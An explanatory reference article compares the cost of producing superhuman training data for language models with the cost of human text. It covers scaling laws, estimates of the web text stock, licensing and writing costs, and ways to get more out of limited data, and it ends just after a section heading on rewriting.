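# The cost of producing superhuman training data, compared with human-generated data

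## What superhuman training data is, and what goes into its cost

Superhuman training data show a skill or result better than the best that people have recorded or could readily demonstrate. Examples include a proof that no mathematician had found and the moves of a Go program that plays better than any human champion. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gained most of their knowledge from ordinary human writing, so developers who want models to surpass what that writing contains need something else to train them on.

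Human writing was cheap to use as training data because people had already filled the web with it for their own reasons, and developers could copy it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, put the cost of collecting this text at virtually nothing. They estimate that paying people to write it from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training runs that used it, even at very low wages. Will DePue, in the opinion piece *A Stargate for Data* (2026), calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy" to the field. No comparable stock of better-than-human work exists, so someone has to produce it, usually through many failed attempts, and then find out which attempts were right.

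### How a model learns from data

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of a word in English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output) to reduce the error. This makes the model better at predicting what the writer put next, including any mistakes, but does not reward correct answers as such.

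In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. A task consists of an instruction and a way of scoring the result, and the environment is the software or setting in which the model acts. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the trade for research institute Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, give the example of a software project with a bug. The environment supplies the code and the tools to edit it, the instruction is to fix the bug, and a set of automatic tests checks whether the fix works. The verifier is whatever decides if an answer is right. In this example it is the tests, but on other tasks it may be a proof checker, a grading model, a human expert or a laboratory experiment. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that succeed is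 the pass rate.

Pass rates affect cost because they limit how long a task is useful for training. Common RL methods compare several rollouts of the same task and favour the better ones, so the model learns nothing if every rollout fails or every one succeeds. Several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a developer might drop the task for harder ones. A developer whose model keeps improving therefore has to keep buying or building new tasks.

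### Why more computing power needs more data

The usual way to reason about the amount of data is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and arrived at this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token; N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, since human text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error added by the limited amount of training text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, but by less and less.

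The computation needed for a training run follows a simpler rule, C ≈ 6ND. Each parameter requires about six arithmetic operations per token, roughly two for the model's prediction and four for calculating the correction. A developer with a fixed computing budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more text. If the budget grows and the developer uses all of the increase to enlarge the model, the data penalty stays the same, and the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β however large the model becomes.

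Hoffmann and colleagues found that as training compute grows, it is best to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion, each roughly with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute therefore calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. They tested this rule by comparing Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Both used about the same compute, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) used it to project demand for training data as D = √(20C/6), where D is the number of tokens and C is training compute, and compared that demand with the finite stock of public text.

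An important limitation for superhuman data is that the law's loss measures only how well a model predicts what people wrote. A model that reached E would predict human text perfectly, but nothing in the formula implies that it would give better answers than people do. D also counts tokens regardless of content, so a trillion tokens of forum chatter count the same as a trillion tokens of expert proofs.

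### The human-quality ceiling

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson proposes the term "human-quality ceiling" for the line between human-generated and superhuman data. The ceiling is the quality of the best data that one could easily derive from human expertise or from things people have built. An expert's step-by-step record of how to design a machine-learning experiment is at about the ceiling, while a skilled undergraduate's demonstration is below it. Davidson's example of data above the ceiling is demonstrations by a future superintelligence, but Go already provides a real example. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned from human games and beat the best human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and became stronger still. By the end of its training, it was learning from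 better Go than any human had played.

Davidson admits that the concept is vague. The ceiling also differs in every field, and its position depends heavily on what counts as "easily". The concept is useful because developers do different work on either side of the ceiling. Below it, a developer extracts quality that already exists by filtering out bad web pages, paying a banker to build a financial model, or having an AI rebuild software that people once wrote. Above it, there is nothing to extract, so the developer has to construct the better example. Davidson expects this to be harder but still possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. He says human experts already build RL environments that yield data above the ceiling.

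Superhuman data are easy to confuse with synthetic data, meaning data written by a model. Most synthetic data are no better than human work, and often aren't meant to be. Datology AI, a company that curates training data, cites TinyStories, Microsoft's Phi models and the Cosmopedia corpus as cases where developers used large models to write training text for small ones. The small model cheaply learns some of what the large model could already do. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on the site of the AI company Hugging Face, describes how worked solutions from the Chinese reasoning model R1 were enough to give much smaller models the same behaviour.

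A model's output can be more valuable than its ordinary work when the process adds something from outside the model. The essay names a source document that keeps the facts straight and a check that rejects wrong answers. With a reliable check, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries can produce a dataset of only correct solutions. Some superhuman data has no AI author. For example, the result of a new experiment is something nobody knew before, whoever ran it.

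### How far human data can take a model

A model trained without superhuman data is not strictly limited to human level, though the Hugging Face essay may well be right that with such data "we would train superhuman models by now". In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on records of online games, leaving out every player above a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500, but only at low "temperature", a setting that makes a model pick its likeliest move nearly every time. The effect resembles a majority vote, which removes blunders because different weak players make different ones. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

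*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform each of its sources. It can average out their independent errors, as in chess. It can take each answer from whoever knows the subject, provided that experts write mostly about what they know. Or it can combine one expert's facts with another's to answer a question neither could. In the paper's test of averaging, simulated experts wrote about a made-up world, and each had only 20% of the facts right. A model that learned from 100 of them answered over 80% of the questions correctly. The experiment was designed so that the experts' errors were independent, which helps averaging. Real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, as the paper notes.

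The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a more ambitious argument in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* The sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night without ever working out the law behind it. An AI that had to predict his next entry would do better the more it understood planetary motion, so training would push it past Brahe. This argument seems right in principle. The supplement adds that current AI designs may not be enough, and mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

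None of these routes removes the need for new data. Averaging combines what the members of a crowd know, but it cannot correct errors they share. Combining facts works only if someone has recorded them. Even the Brahe argument depends on decades of observation, and an AI with no entries for Mars would have had nothing to predict. Villalobos and colleagues similarly argue that models will probably have to learn from interaction with the real world at some point if they are to surpass human knowledge of it.

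### Quantity, quality and coverage

"More data" can mean several things, and they cost different amounts. Davidson uses a breakdown that he credits to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means that developers need more of the kind of data they already have, such as more Wikipedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means that the data include a skill but demonstrate it badly. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, and so would deleting the poor examples. A shortage of coverage means that the knowledge or skill is absent from the data. Davidson gives the example of operating factory machines, and a subtler one in which a developer has plenty of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them. Science has the same gap on a larger scale, because papers report results, but the failed runs and the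 arguments over what to measure next mostly go unrecorded.

Superhuman data mainly addresses the shortage of quality once human examples have run out. It can also fill gaps in coverage, since a new scientific finding is knowledge that no existing text contains. More human-level data does neither. Davidson applies the scheme to AI systems speeding up their own development, and concludes that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it.

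### The cost account

To compare such different goods, it helps to put them into one sum. The following account is this reference's own and does not come from the literature:

cost per usable item = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ (share of attempts that are right and accepted) + (cost of building the task) ÷ (its uses)

A usable item is one example fit to train on, and "uses" is the number of usable items a task yields over its life. Human web text is a special case. The writers bore the cost of the attempts, nobody had to build a task, and the developer pays for collection and filtering. Villalobos and colleagues believe that only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on, but discarding the rest matters little because the developer did not pay for the attempts.

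It matters a great deal once a developer pays for the attempts. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a rollout to use about 500,000 tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50 at a retail price of $15 per million tokens. With 64 rollouts per training run and five runs, one task would use 320 rollouts, or $2,400 of computing. They write for Mechanize, a firm that sells RL tasks and so gains when buyers value them highly. The example below assumes that this task cost $1,000 to build, within the range of $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain report. Its checking costs and success rates are invented.

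| Case | Attempt and check | Share right and accepted | Attempts and checks per usable item | Building cost per usable item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check at $0.50 | $8.00 | 10% | $80 | $31 | $111 |
| Same check, harder problem | $8.00 | 1% | $800 | $313 | $1,113 |
| Expert check at $100 | $107.50 | 10% | $1,075 | $31 | $1,106 |

If the model's success rate falls tenfold, the whole cost per item rises tenfold, because the cost of building the task is also spread over fewer items. Replacing the automatic check with an expert raises the cost by about as much, even if the success rate stays the same. Both can happen at once above the human-quality ceiling, because the problems are harder and fewer people can judge the answers. This didn't happen with Go because the rules determine the winner at almost no cost.

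The building cost depends heavily on reuse. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that a website replica used for training costs about $20,000, and reports that developers buy it once and keep it for later models. If a replica supports 200 tasks, its price works out to $100 per task.

This account suits training in which a developer keeps the right answers and discards the rest. It fits RL less well, because RL also learns from failed rollouts by comparing them with successful ones. The more natural unit for RL is a task with its whole group of rollouts, and a low pass rate is less wasteful than it appears in the table unless it is close to zero. The sum also leaves out the harm from wrong answers that a verifier accepts.

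Waiting time has to be counted separately, because money does not always shorten it. A developer can rent ten times as many chips and run ten times as many attempts at once. But Mars appears to reverse its course across the sky only about once every 26 months, and an astronomer repeating Tycho Brahe's observations today would have to wait for it even with unlimited funds.

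## How much human text there is and what it costs

Nobody has counted all the text on the web, so every figure is an estimate from samples. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the best-known estimate in a 2024 revision of their 2022 paper. They put the stock of public human text fit for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it by around 2028 if trends continued.

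### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues started with the pages that search engines list, using Google's index as a proxy. To estimate its size, they chose 100 words ranging from common to rare, measured how often each appears in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate from the 100 words was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The size of the index is the most uncertain input to their estimate of how much text there is.

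The average web page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and a token takes up about four bytes. For 250 billion pages, that gives about 440 trillion tokens (250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4). The published median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that draws each input from a range, and it is probably higher than 440 trillion because the ranges extend further towards more text than towards less.

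The paper also checks its estimate against the amount of text people upload. User statistics from the large platforms suggest that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling that by the number of internet users in each year and adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text that search engines cannot reach, so it serves as an upper limit on the size of the indexed web.

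Two adjustments turn the 510 trillion tokens of web text into an estimate of the usable stock. The first removes poor text, leaving the 10 to 40% worth training on. In one of the experiments behind that range, models did best when trained on about a tenth of the original web sample, and adding the rest brought no apparent benefit. The second adjustment allows for repetition, since a model can learn more by training on the same text again. Earlier research estimated that repetition could add at most 3 to 15 times the original dataset. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5 because repeating the text enough times to reach 15 would be very inefficient. If a fifth of the web text is good and repetition triples its value, the usable stock is about 306 trillion tokens.

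The 300 trillion therefore counts repeated training on the same text, and the distinct text comes to only about 100 trillion tokens. The estimate also depends on what developers know how to do with text. In 2022 the same team counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality data. According to Epoch AI's own summary, the team expected developers to use it up by 2024; Fortune (2024) gave the date as 2026. The estimate rose thirtyfold in two years because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could match or beat books and papers as training data, and that models could train on them repeatedly without much loss.

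### When developers would use all of it

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the demand for training text from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, and found that training datasets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The largest datasets of known size were then around 10 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion). If that trend continued, they would pass 1,000 trillion tokens by the end of the decade.

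Such growth is only possible if developers can also afford the computing, so a second projection starts from expected training compute and applies the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. It stays close to the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows. The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight. Its median date for demand to catch up with supply is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run at that point would use about 5×10²⁸ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps measured by C in the scaling law), about a thousand times the estimates for GPT-4.

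The paper also gives the size of the dataset at this crossing point as about 4×10¹⁴ (400 trillion) tokens, which seems to conflict with a stock of 300 trillion. The formula D = √(20C/6) gives 4.1×10¹⁴ when C = 5×10²⁸. Villalobos and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the web's growth could account for it. They allow for growth of 0 to 10% a year, and Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, put it at about 7% in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* At 7%, 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 393 trillion by 2028. Rounding may also contribute, and the gap is small compared with an interval that spans a factor of ten.

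Errors in the stock shift the date less than one might expect, because a much larger supply does not last much longer when demand more than doubles every year. Villalobos told Nature in December 2024 that even ten times as much data would allow only about three more years of scaling.

### Overtraining

The 2028 date assumes that developers choose the model size that gives the best performance for a given amount of training compute. In practice they often build a smaller model and train it on more text, which is called overtraining. The model is slightly worse than it could have been, but each use costs less, and for a popular product the savings can easily outweigh the loss. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had 214 training tokens per parameter, about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio.

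Overtraining by a factor of five means using five times as many tokens per parameter. If training compute stays the same, C = 6ND implies a model smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and a dataset larger by the same factor. Developers would then use up the stock in 2027, a year earlier, with a training run of about 6×10²⁷ FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would make the dataset ten times larger and bring the date forward to 2025.

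Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much overtraining would be most profitable, using a simple model in which demand rises with a model's quality and falls with its price. Their estimates ranged from almost none to about a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price, and they chose fivefold as a reasonable value. A hundredfold is unlikely at the frontier, because the largest models cost more to overtrain and so tend to be less overtrained than small ones.

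### Later estimates

Epoch AI's later work mostly keeps the text estimate and adds other media. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that there are about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. Including all the uncertainties, the total available by 2030 ranges from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The top of this range requires generous assumptions at every step, such as 100 tokens per image and ten passes over the data. Epoch AI also found too little research to say whether training on video improves a model's command of language.

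In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* repeated the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for public text, and put the growth of training datasets slightly higher, at 2.7 times a year. On that trend, developers could still use the whole stock before 2030. But Epoch AI thought growth in human-written training data might slow, because developers were moving compute to reasoning training, a form of RL on problems with checkable answers. For example, by one estimate, the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made data, from which the model generated trillions of tokens.

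### Private text and conversations

All these estimates concern public data. In 2024, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data* that only open data were running out. He accepted that no large areas of web text were left to scrape. He expected the shortage to hurt developers of open models, while companies like OpenAI and Google would turn to synthetic data, video and paid human work. Part of his evidence was that big technology companies kept raising their investment, but their confidence could have been misplaced.

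Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, and that messaging apps hold about as much. In 2020, Meta's apps alone carried 100 billion messages a day. Adding a high estimate of the indexed web could bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens. But with private text included, the stock would be fully used only about a year and a half later. The estimate also makes no deduction for quality, although the average message in one WhatsApp sample was under six words long.

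Access is a bigger obstacle than quantity. The text is split between rival companies, and people wrote it without expecting anyone to train on it. Nature reported that Zoom's terms rule out training on customers' content, while the transcription service Otter trains on recordings after removing identifying details. Elon Musk has said that AI training has exhausted "all human data", a claim OpenMined disputes in *No, AI hasn't run out of data*. His claim is plainly wrong if it includes private text, although no single developer could get all of that text.

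Chatbot developers already have another source of text in their users' conversations. OpenAI's models reportedly generated about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, roughly the size of a large training dataset. The human part of these conversations, which consists of questions, corrections and complaints, is presumably much smaller. It may still be valuable, since it shows what people want done and where the model fails.

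### The price of collecting text

Scraping is the cheapest way to get text. Common Crawl offers more than 250 billion pages for free, so a developer mainly pays for the staff and computing needed to filter them. The developer can spread that cost over trillions of tokens. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the main constraint.

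However, the free supply is getting harder to use. Shayne Longpre, who leads a group that audits AI datasets, worked with colleagues to study the most heavily used, highest-quality web sources. According to Nature, they found that websites had barred crawlers from less than 3% of this text in 2023, and from 20 to 33% a year later. Some AI companies reportedly ignore requests not to crawl. They can still copy the text for free, but they may be sued.

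### The price of a licence

A licence gives the developer permission to use the text, and sometimes easier access to it. OpenAI has signed agreements with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *Time* and Vox Media, among others. Lambert cites a rumour that Reddit's data contracts cost about $60 million a year, which he says could instead pay for a cluster of 2,000 to 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Dividing one year's fee by the amount of Reddit text gives a rough price per token. Reddit makes up 3.4% of Dolma, an open dataset of three trillion tokens. That is about 100 billion tokens, which puts the price at $600 per million. Villalobos and colleagues roughly estimate that everything ever posted on the site comes to 600 billion tokens, which would put the price at $100 per million. A contract that runs for several years would cost more in total, while adding fairly little new text each year.

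Neither figure reflects what it cost to write the posts, since Reddit's users wrote them for nothing. Developers could also scrape most of this text for free before the site changed its policy. Lambert suspects that such deals are largely a legal strategy, and that rich companies don't mind paying a price that smaller rivals cannot afford. Epoch AI argues that a newspaper can negotiate a licence because it can afford to sue, whereas a blogger would struggle even to prove that a model had trained on the blog. Licence fees thus depend a good deal on the owner's bargaining power and are a poor guide to the text's value for training.

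### The price of writing it again

Kandpal and Raffel studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 whose dataset sizes were known. For each model, they estimated the cost of training, based on hardware, energy and, in some cases, staff, and the cost of paying people to write as many words as the dataset contained.

The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, research or revise, and that they earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. It also ignores quality, so a word in a textbook costs the same as a word in an advertisement. Under these assumptions, a novel costs $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* costs $85,560. The real 15th edition of the *Britannica* cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

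Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are about 11 trillion words. At 1,800 words an hour, writing them would take 6.25 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by about three million people. At $3.85 an hour, that would cost roughly $24 billion.

For GPT-4, the dataset would have cost about 300 times as much as the training run. For DeepSeek-V3 the factor was 6,000, well above the range of 10 to 1,000 that Kandpal and Raffel give in their summary. The low cost of the training run may explain that ratio as much as the high cost of the text does. They also compared the cost of the data with the annual revenue of ten AI developers. The data cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of them, and more than the entire annual revenue for three.

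Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers should compensate the writers. They acknowledge the opposing view that a model learns from text much as an engineer learns from a blog post, and that the engineer owes the blogger nothing. This dispute over who should pay does not change the estimate of the labour.

The estimate could be higher or lower than what a developer would actually spend. The price per word is surely too low for writing that takes thought. But the number of words is too high, because no developer who had to pay for each one would order 15 trillion tokens of ordinary web text. It would buy less, choose more carefully and train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues also considered hiring writers on this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for a year, would produce 70 trillion words at a cost of hundreds of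 billions of dollars. They judged this uneconomical for general pretraining but possibly worthwhile for small amounts of particular kinds of data.

### Which price to compare with

These prices differ enormously when expressed per million tokens (about 750,000 words). The table also includes Lambert's 2024 figure for having OpenAI's GPT-4o write the text, at the half-price rate for non-urgent jobs.

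| Way of getting a million tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Scraping public web pages | Close to zero |
| Generating text with GPT-4o (2024) | $7.50 |
| Licensing Reddit for one year, at the rumoured fee | $100–600 |
| Paying people to write, at Kandpal and Raffel's rates | $1,600 |
| Paying for text at the cost of the *Britannica* | $600,000 |

Superhuman data can look expensive or cheap, depending on which row one compares them with. The cheapest usable item in the first section's illustrative account cost $111. Suppose it is a worked solution of 1,000 words. Scraping that many words costs practically nothing, and having someone type them at Kandpal and Raffel's rates costs about $2. Careful human writing of the same length costs $800 at the *Britannica*'s rate, about seven times as much as the item.

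The price of scraping is the right comparison only while good public text is left to scrape, because a developer cannot count on others to pay for text that has not been written yet. Once public text runs short, the alternative to generating a new synthetic example is to license text or pay a writer. If the web never showed the skill, as with the unrecorded steps behind a finished financial model, the developer has to hire someone who has it, at well over $3.85 an hour.

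## Getting more from the same text: repetition, larger models and rewriting

Before paying for new text, a developer can try to get more out of the text it already has by training on it several times, building a larger model (which needs less text to reach a given loss), or having a model rewrite it in other words. With each method, the developer spends money on computing instead of writers' wages. The savings eventually run out, and how soon that happens determines how long the developer can put off buying new data.

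### Training on the same text again

Most early large language models were trained on each document once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested how much worse models perform when text is repeated. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. They trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model on four passes over 44 billion tokens, and an identical model on a single pass over 178 billion. The model trained on repeated text had a loss only 0.5% higher.

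They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are equivalent to 3.7U fresh tokens, nearly as good as 4U. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5U, and the limit is 16U, however many passes are made. The previous section's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens assumed that repetition triples the value of the text, which takes just over three passes under this formula.

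Later research suggests that the formula overstates the benefit of repetition, because it implies that repetition never does harm. A model trained too often on the same text starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises (overfitting). Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but left it out of the formula because they expected better training settings to prevent it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the scaling law. In its simplest form, the penalty is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant, so it grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks with the amount of distinct text.

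The difference matters for how a developer should spend its computing. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the older formula recommended a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better.)

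Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by finding how much fresh text would give the same loss. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after about four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. This looks worse than the 0.5% higher loss that Muennighoff and colleagues found, partly because it is measured in fresh text rather than loss, and late in training even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of fresh text.

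The result is good for developers who overtrain small models, because more tokens per parameter let them repeat the text more often. The order of the text also matters, since loss rose considerably when Chai and Xiong replayed each portion of the data several times in a row instead of spreading the repeats across the whole run.

Their largest models had about 2 billion parameters, and it is unclear how many passes a frontier model can make. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that in linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning, the useful number of passes grows slowly with dataset size. Small language models behaved similarly in the paper's experiments. However, most frontier models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Eric Tramel, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, reports in the lecture slides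 *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026) that practitioners see harm in these models after about two passes. This evidence isn't from a controlled experiment, but it concerns the kind of model that matters most here.

### Using more computing to save text

Better training settings delay overfitting. The most important one is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so makes memorising harder. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model they could train on only 200 million tokens if computing were unlimited. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With it, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as their standard method would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

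Kim and colleagues gained more from an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every request. They partly solved this by training one small model on the output of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit.

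Other work in 2026 has added smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random words in the input during part of the training to make the model rely less on memorised passages. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found how to adjust weight decay and the learning rate (the size of each training step) as the model and the number of passes grow. Combined with ensembles, this lowered perplexity by 14% compared with an earlier recipe on 100 million tokens. Under the earlier recipe, the loss started to rise again once compute passed a modest level.

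Saving data this way takes an enormous amount of computing. The Chinchilla rule would pair 200 million tokens with a model of about 10 million parameters, trained for a single pass. Training five models, each 140 times that size, for about 16 passes takes roughly 11,000 times the compute. Nobody could multiply the cost of a frontier training run by close to that much. The experiments are also tiny. Llama 3 was trained on 75,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiment. They repeated their tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the gains to persist beyond that, but this too is an extrapolation.

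The method may be more useful where good text is scarce and a capable model already exists. Kim and colleagues further trained an ensemble of eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly above a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of that gain came from a simple change to the batch size (the number of examples per training step), so the single copy might also have scored higher with that change.

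### The most a larger model can save

A larger model learns more from each token, but the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β limits how much text this can save.

Suppose a developer has split its compute between parameters and tokens in the best possible way. Because C = 6ND, raising N by 1% costs as much as raising D by 1%. At the best split, both must therefore lower the loss by the same amount, which means

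α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The size penalty, A/N^α, is then β/α times the data penalty, B/D^β, and the two together come to (1 + β/α)·B/D^β. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size penalty disappears. The developer can then reduce the data until the data penalty alone is as large as the two were together. Call this smaller dataset D₀:

B/D₀^β = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β, so D/D₀ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, so even an infinitely large model would need more than a ninth of the original text to reach the same loss. If both exponents were 0.30, the 8.5 would become about 10.

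Much of the saving in text comes from the first increases in model size. A model ten times larger needs 3.7 times less text and 2.7 times more compute to train. A model a hundred times larger needs 6 times less text and 17 times more compute. Each use of the model also takes about ten or a hundred times as much compute, which these training figures don't include.

The law describes training with a single pass over the text, and Xu and colleagues found that it fits badly when models train on the same text repeatedly. It implies that increasing the text from 100 million to 400 million tokens reduces the loss equally for models of every size, but in their experiments larger models benefited more. The factor of 8.5 is therefore a rough guide to ordinary training, and other methods may do better. This factor also can't simply be multiplied by the 3.75 from ensembles, because the standard method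 in that comparison already used large models and repeated passes.

### How much text a person needs

People learn language from far less text than this. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times what a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times. An infinitely large model would need about 1.2 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, which is still some 6,000 times what a person gets. Patel estimates that larger models can reduce the data needed by at most about tenfold, and concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

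The comparison somewhat overstates the gap between models and people. A frontier model learns dozens of languages along with law, medicine and programming, which no person does. Developers also overtrain, using more text than the model's level of skill requires. But the gap remains for single skills. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier life all count as training.

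Patel rejects the objection that evolution trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts from nothing. He argues that the genome is too small to hold the result of such training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. He adds that evolution cannot explain why a pretrained model still needs so many more examples than an educated adult to learn one more skill.

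The argument about size is convincing about stored knowledge, but it does not show that evolution contributed little, because a short set of instructions can describe a very good way of learning. Evolution may well be why people need so little text. Even so, developers cannot use this explanation to close the gap, because they have no access to whatever evolution found.

Another objection is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel accepts that this could raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the ratio to between a hundred and several thousand for most models. He replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so the extra input can't be what makes people intelligent. He also says deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language.

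This reply is weaker than the first. A blind person still hears and touches things, and a deaf person still sees, so the examples show only that neither sight nor hearing is essential on its own. Signing is also language, and someone who grows up with it may receive a lot of language that way. The senses could therefore account for a large part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

The comparison does show that much more efficient learning is physically possible. The limit of 8.5 comes from current training methods, not the text. To exceed it, someone, perhaps an AI system, would have to invent a better learning algorithm, and developers can't count on that when budgeting for data. Patel also points out that inefficient learning can still be worthwhile, because one trained model can use what it has learned in billions of conversations.

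### Having a model rewrite the text

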